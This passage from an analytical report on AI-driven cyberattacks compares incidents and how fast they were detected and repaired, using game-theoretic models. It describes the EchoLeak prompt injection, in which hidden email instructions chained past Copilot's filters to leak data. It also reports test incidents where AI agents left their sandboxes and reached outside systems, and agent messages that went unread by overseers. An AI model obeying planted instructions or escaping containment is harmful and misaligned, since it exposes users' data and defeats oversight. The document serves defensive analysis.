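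Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that, according to the NCSC, attacks with AI agents had become much more common since September 2026, with incidents in several sectors. Attackers were pairing software originally designed for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC found that the agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. However, they exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools did not let attackers do anything beyond a typical attacker's abilities.

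Discussing an attack on a cloud system, an expert quoted by SecurityBrief UK said that the technique wasn't novel, but that such a break-in used to take weeks and can now take 72 hours.

### Hidden instructions in a deployed assistant

Tests such as those of Wallace and colleagues measure how often planted instructions work once an agent reads them, not how often attackers plant them, so the rate of real attacks on deployed agents remains unclear. Researchers keep finding ways to carry out such attacks, and SecurityBrief UK mentions a critical flaw of this type in a GitHub product for AI agents.

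EchoLeak, an older case with a known repair time, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. The security researchers Aim Labs described it in June 2025. An outsider could send an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later drew on that email to answer an employee's question, it could leak private data without the employee clicking on anything.

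The attack had to get past a filter for planted instructions, checks on links in Copilot's answers, and limits on which sites the answers could load content from. Each defense had a gap, and the attack worked because it combined the gaps. It also needed the capabilities from the dangerous set in the newspaper's office (access to private files and a way to send data out), plus a way for an outsider to give the assistant instructions.

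Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May. There was no evidence that anyone had used it against customers, but an attacker who found it when Aim Labs did could have used it for about four months. That is more than 180 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy.

### The cases side by side

The table compares these cases on the features that matter most to the models. Dashes mark unknowns.

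| Case | Techniques | Steps | Would stopping one step have been enough? | Who detected or disclosed it | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Known | Many; a few needed human decisions | Yes for the work done through Claude, if blocking ended the account | Anthropic | About ten days of investigation and account bans |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Known type of attack, new chain | Several safeguards bypassed | Yes | Outside researchers | About four months |
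| Hugging Face, July 2026 | – | At least two: leaving the test environment and entering the platform | Yes, with effective isolation | OpenAI disclosed it | – |
| Anthropic's four incidents, 2026 | Include a malicious software package | – | Yes, by cutting the internet connection | Anthropic disclosed them | – |
| AISI's incident, 2026 | Known type (supply-chain attack) | – | Probably, by restricting internet access | AISI | Some security work remained on 1 October |
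| Attacks reported to the NCSC, autumn 2026 | Known weaknesses | – | Usually, through ordinary security practice | Affected organisations | – |

In nearly every row, one well-placed measure would have stopped the attack as it was carried out. In hindsight, this fits the view that chains favour defenders. But an attacker who is blocked at one step may find another route, and a record of the route taken doesn't show how many others were open. The three test incidents are the clearest exceptions, because an agent with no connection to the outside world can't reach an outside system by any route.

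The repair column has the most gaps, so the models of discovery and repair are hard to apply. Majumdar and Chavan's deterrence condition requires a repair rate, and the queueing models require the frequency of exceptionally long repairs. Four months for one flaw and ten days for one campaign aren't enough to estimate either. The two figures also measure different things, because banning an account removes one attacker but leaves the weakness in place.

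### Reusing weaknesses until they close

In the game without transfer, an optimal defence leaves every combination equally well guarded, and the attacker spreads attempts evenly. By contrast, the attackers the NCSC describes search widely but exploit familiar weaknesses, and many use the same software. The program that was getting the most attention in November was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission the month before, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

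This is consistent with attackers playing a best response, because real defences are uneven. Martin quotes the NCSC's example of a forgotten key or an unprotected connection, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an agent can find in minutes. The evidence does contradict the assumption that defenders have already evened out their protection. Real networks seem closer to GPT-3.5 in the experiments of Wu and colleagues, where an attacker gained a good deal by probing for weak points.

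Heavy reuse also helps defenders in a way that the basic game leaves out. If thousands of attackers rely on the same few weaknesses, repairing those weaknesses stops most current attacks, much like a repair that covers a whole attack family. Such repairs can defeat a weaker attacker completely but lead a stronger one to search for less familiar combinations. Zero Energy had few ordinary gaps, and both Astra models looked for new ways in, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

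Attackers in the field use cheap models, and nothing in the NCSC's account suggests that they have needed better ones. If easy targets become scarce, they may move to more inventive attacks, provided that models that can find such attacks are cheap and available by then.

### Guarding several goals at once

The basic game also predicts that a defender with a small budget will protect only against the attacker's most likely intent. The network cases offer little support for this. Regular updates, access controls and logging, which AISI recommends after its April test, help regardless of what the intruder wants. Removing an exposed credential, for example, makes theft, sabotage and extortion harder.

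Every intruder in the newspaper's archive has to get through the same login, whatever they are after, so in the game one unit of effort spent there protects cells in many rows. Wu and colleagues allow protection to spread only along a single row, which may suit a chatbot's filter. Models of chatbot safeguards therefore probably understate how much a fixed budget can protect in network security.

NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) concludes that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their attacks. This is close to the game's assumption that attackers' intents are fixed. But Murphy and Stone's argument about neglected companies implies that cheap attacks may still change who gets attacked.

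### How much ordinary security can stop

According to the NCSC, best practice can prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. In AISI's tests, both Astra models broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, although the network followed many of the same practices. These findings are compatible because the NCSC describes the attacks that are common now, while AISI tested two of the strongest models available against a network without common weaknesses.

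"Can prevent" means that the attack would have failed, but the attacker might not have given up. For an attacker who tries thousands of organisations, moving on to an easier victim usually takes the least effort, so good practice protects the companies that adopt it partly by sending attackers elsewhere. If every company adopted it, attackers would have to search harder or stop. The deterrence condition predicts that some would stop, but the falling cost per run on Zero Energy makes that less likely for models of that strength.

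Defenders can use AI too, and the summer's record numbers of software updates suggest that many do. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. But Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that AI will benefit attackers more in the short term, because systems that defend networks on their own aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

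### Attacks that nobody notices

Incident reports over-represent attacks that are easy to detect. The agents in the autumn attacks were noisy, but the NCSC warns that future versions might not be. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 attacks use new techniques, and that victims notice and report half of the familiar attacks but only a tenth of the new ones. They would report 400 familiar attacks and 20 new ones, so new techniques would appear in less than 5% of reports despite being used in 20% of attacks. The finding that attackers use nothing new could therefore partly reflect which attacks victims notice.

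Even large organisations can miss a serious intrusion. Testers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA attacked two operators of critical infrastructure and gained extensive control at both. Only one operator noticed and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). The testers weren't AI agents, and two organisations are too few to estimate a detection rate.

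Who runs the model also affects which attacks become known. Anthropic could uncover the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers worked through its servers, where it could see their requests. When a group runs an open model on its own computers, the developer doesn't see the requests, so it can't detect the attack or ban the account. The victim may notice an intrusion but be unable to tell that an AI agent carried it out. As open models improve, developers' reports will probably cover a shrinking share of attacks. Incidents during testing are more likely to become known because laboratories and AISI keep detailed records of their agents, although the messages between OpenAI's agents went unread for months.

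Public reports also lag behind attacks. On 22 September, Martin wrote that nobody had yet observed a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the rise in software repairs, and on 3 November Martin still described no corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that had begun in September. The statements may partly concern different things, since AI-assisted attacks can multiply while remaining a small share of all attacks. But anyone relying on published reports in early November would have missed a change that was already two months old.
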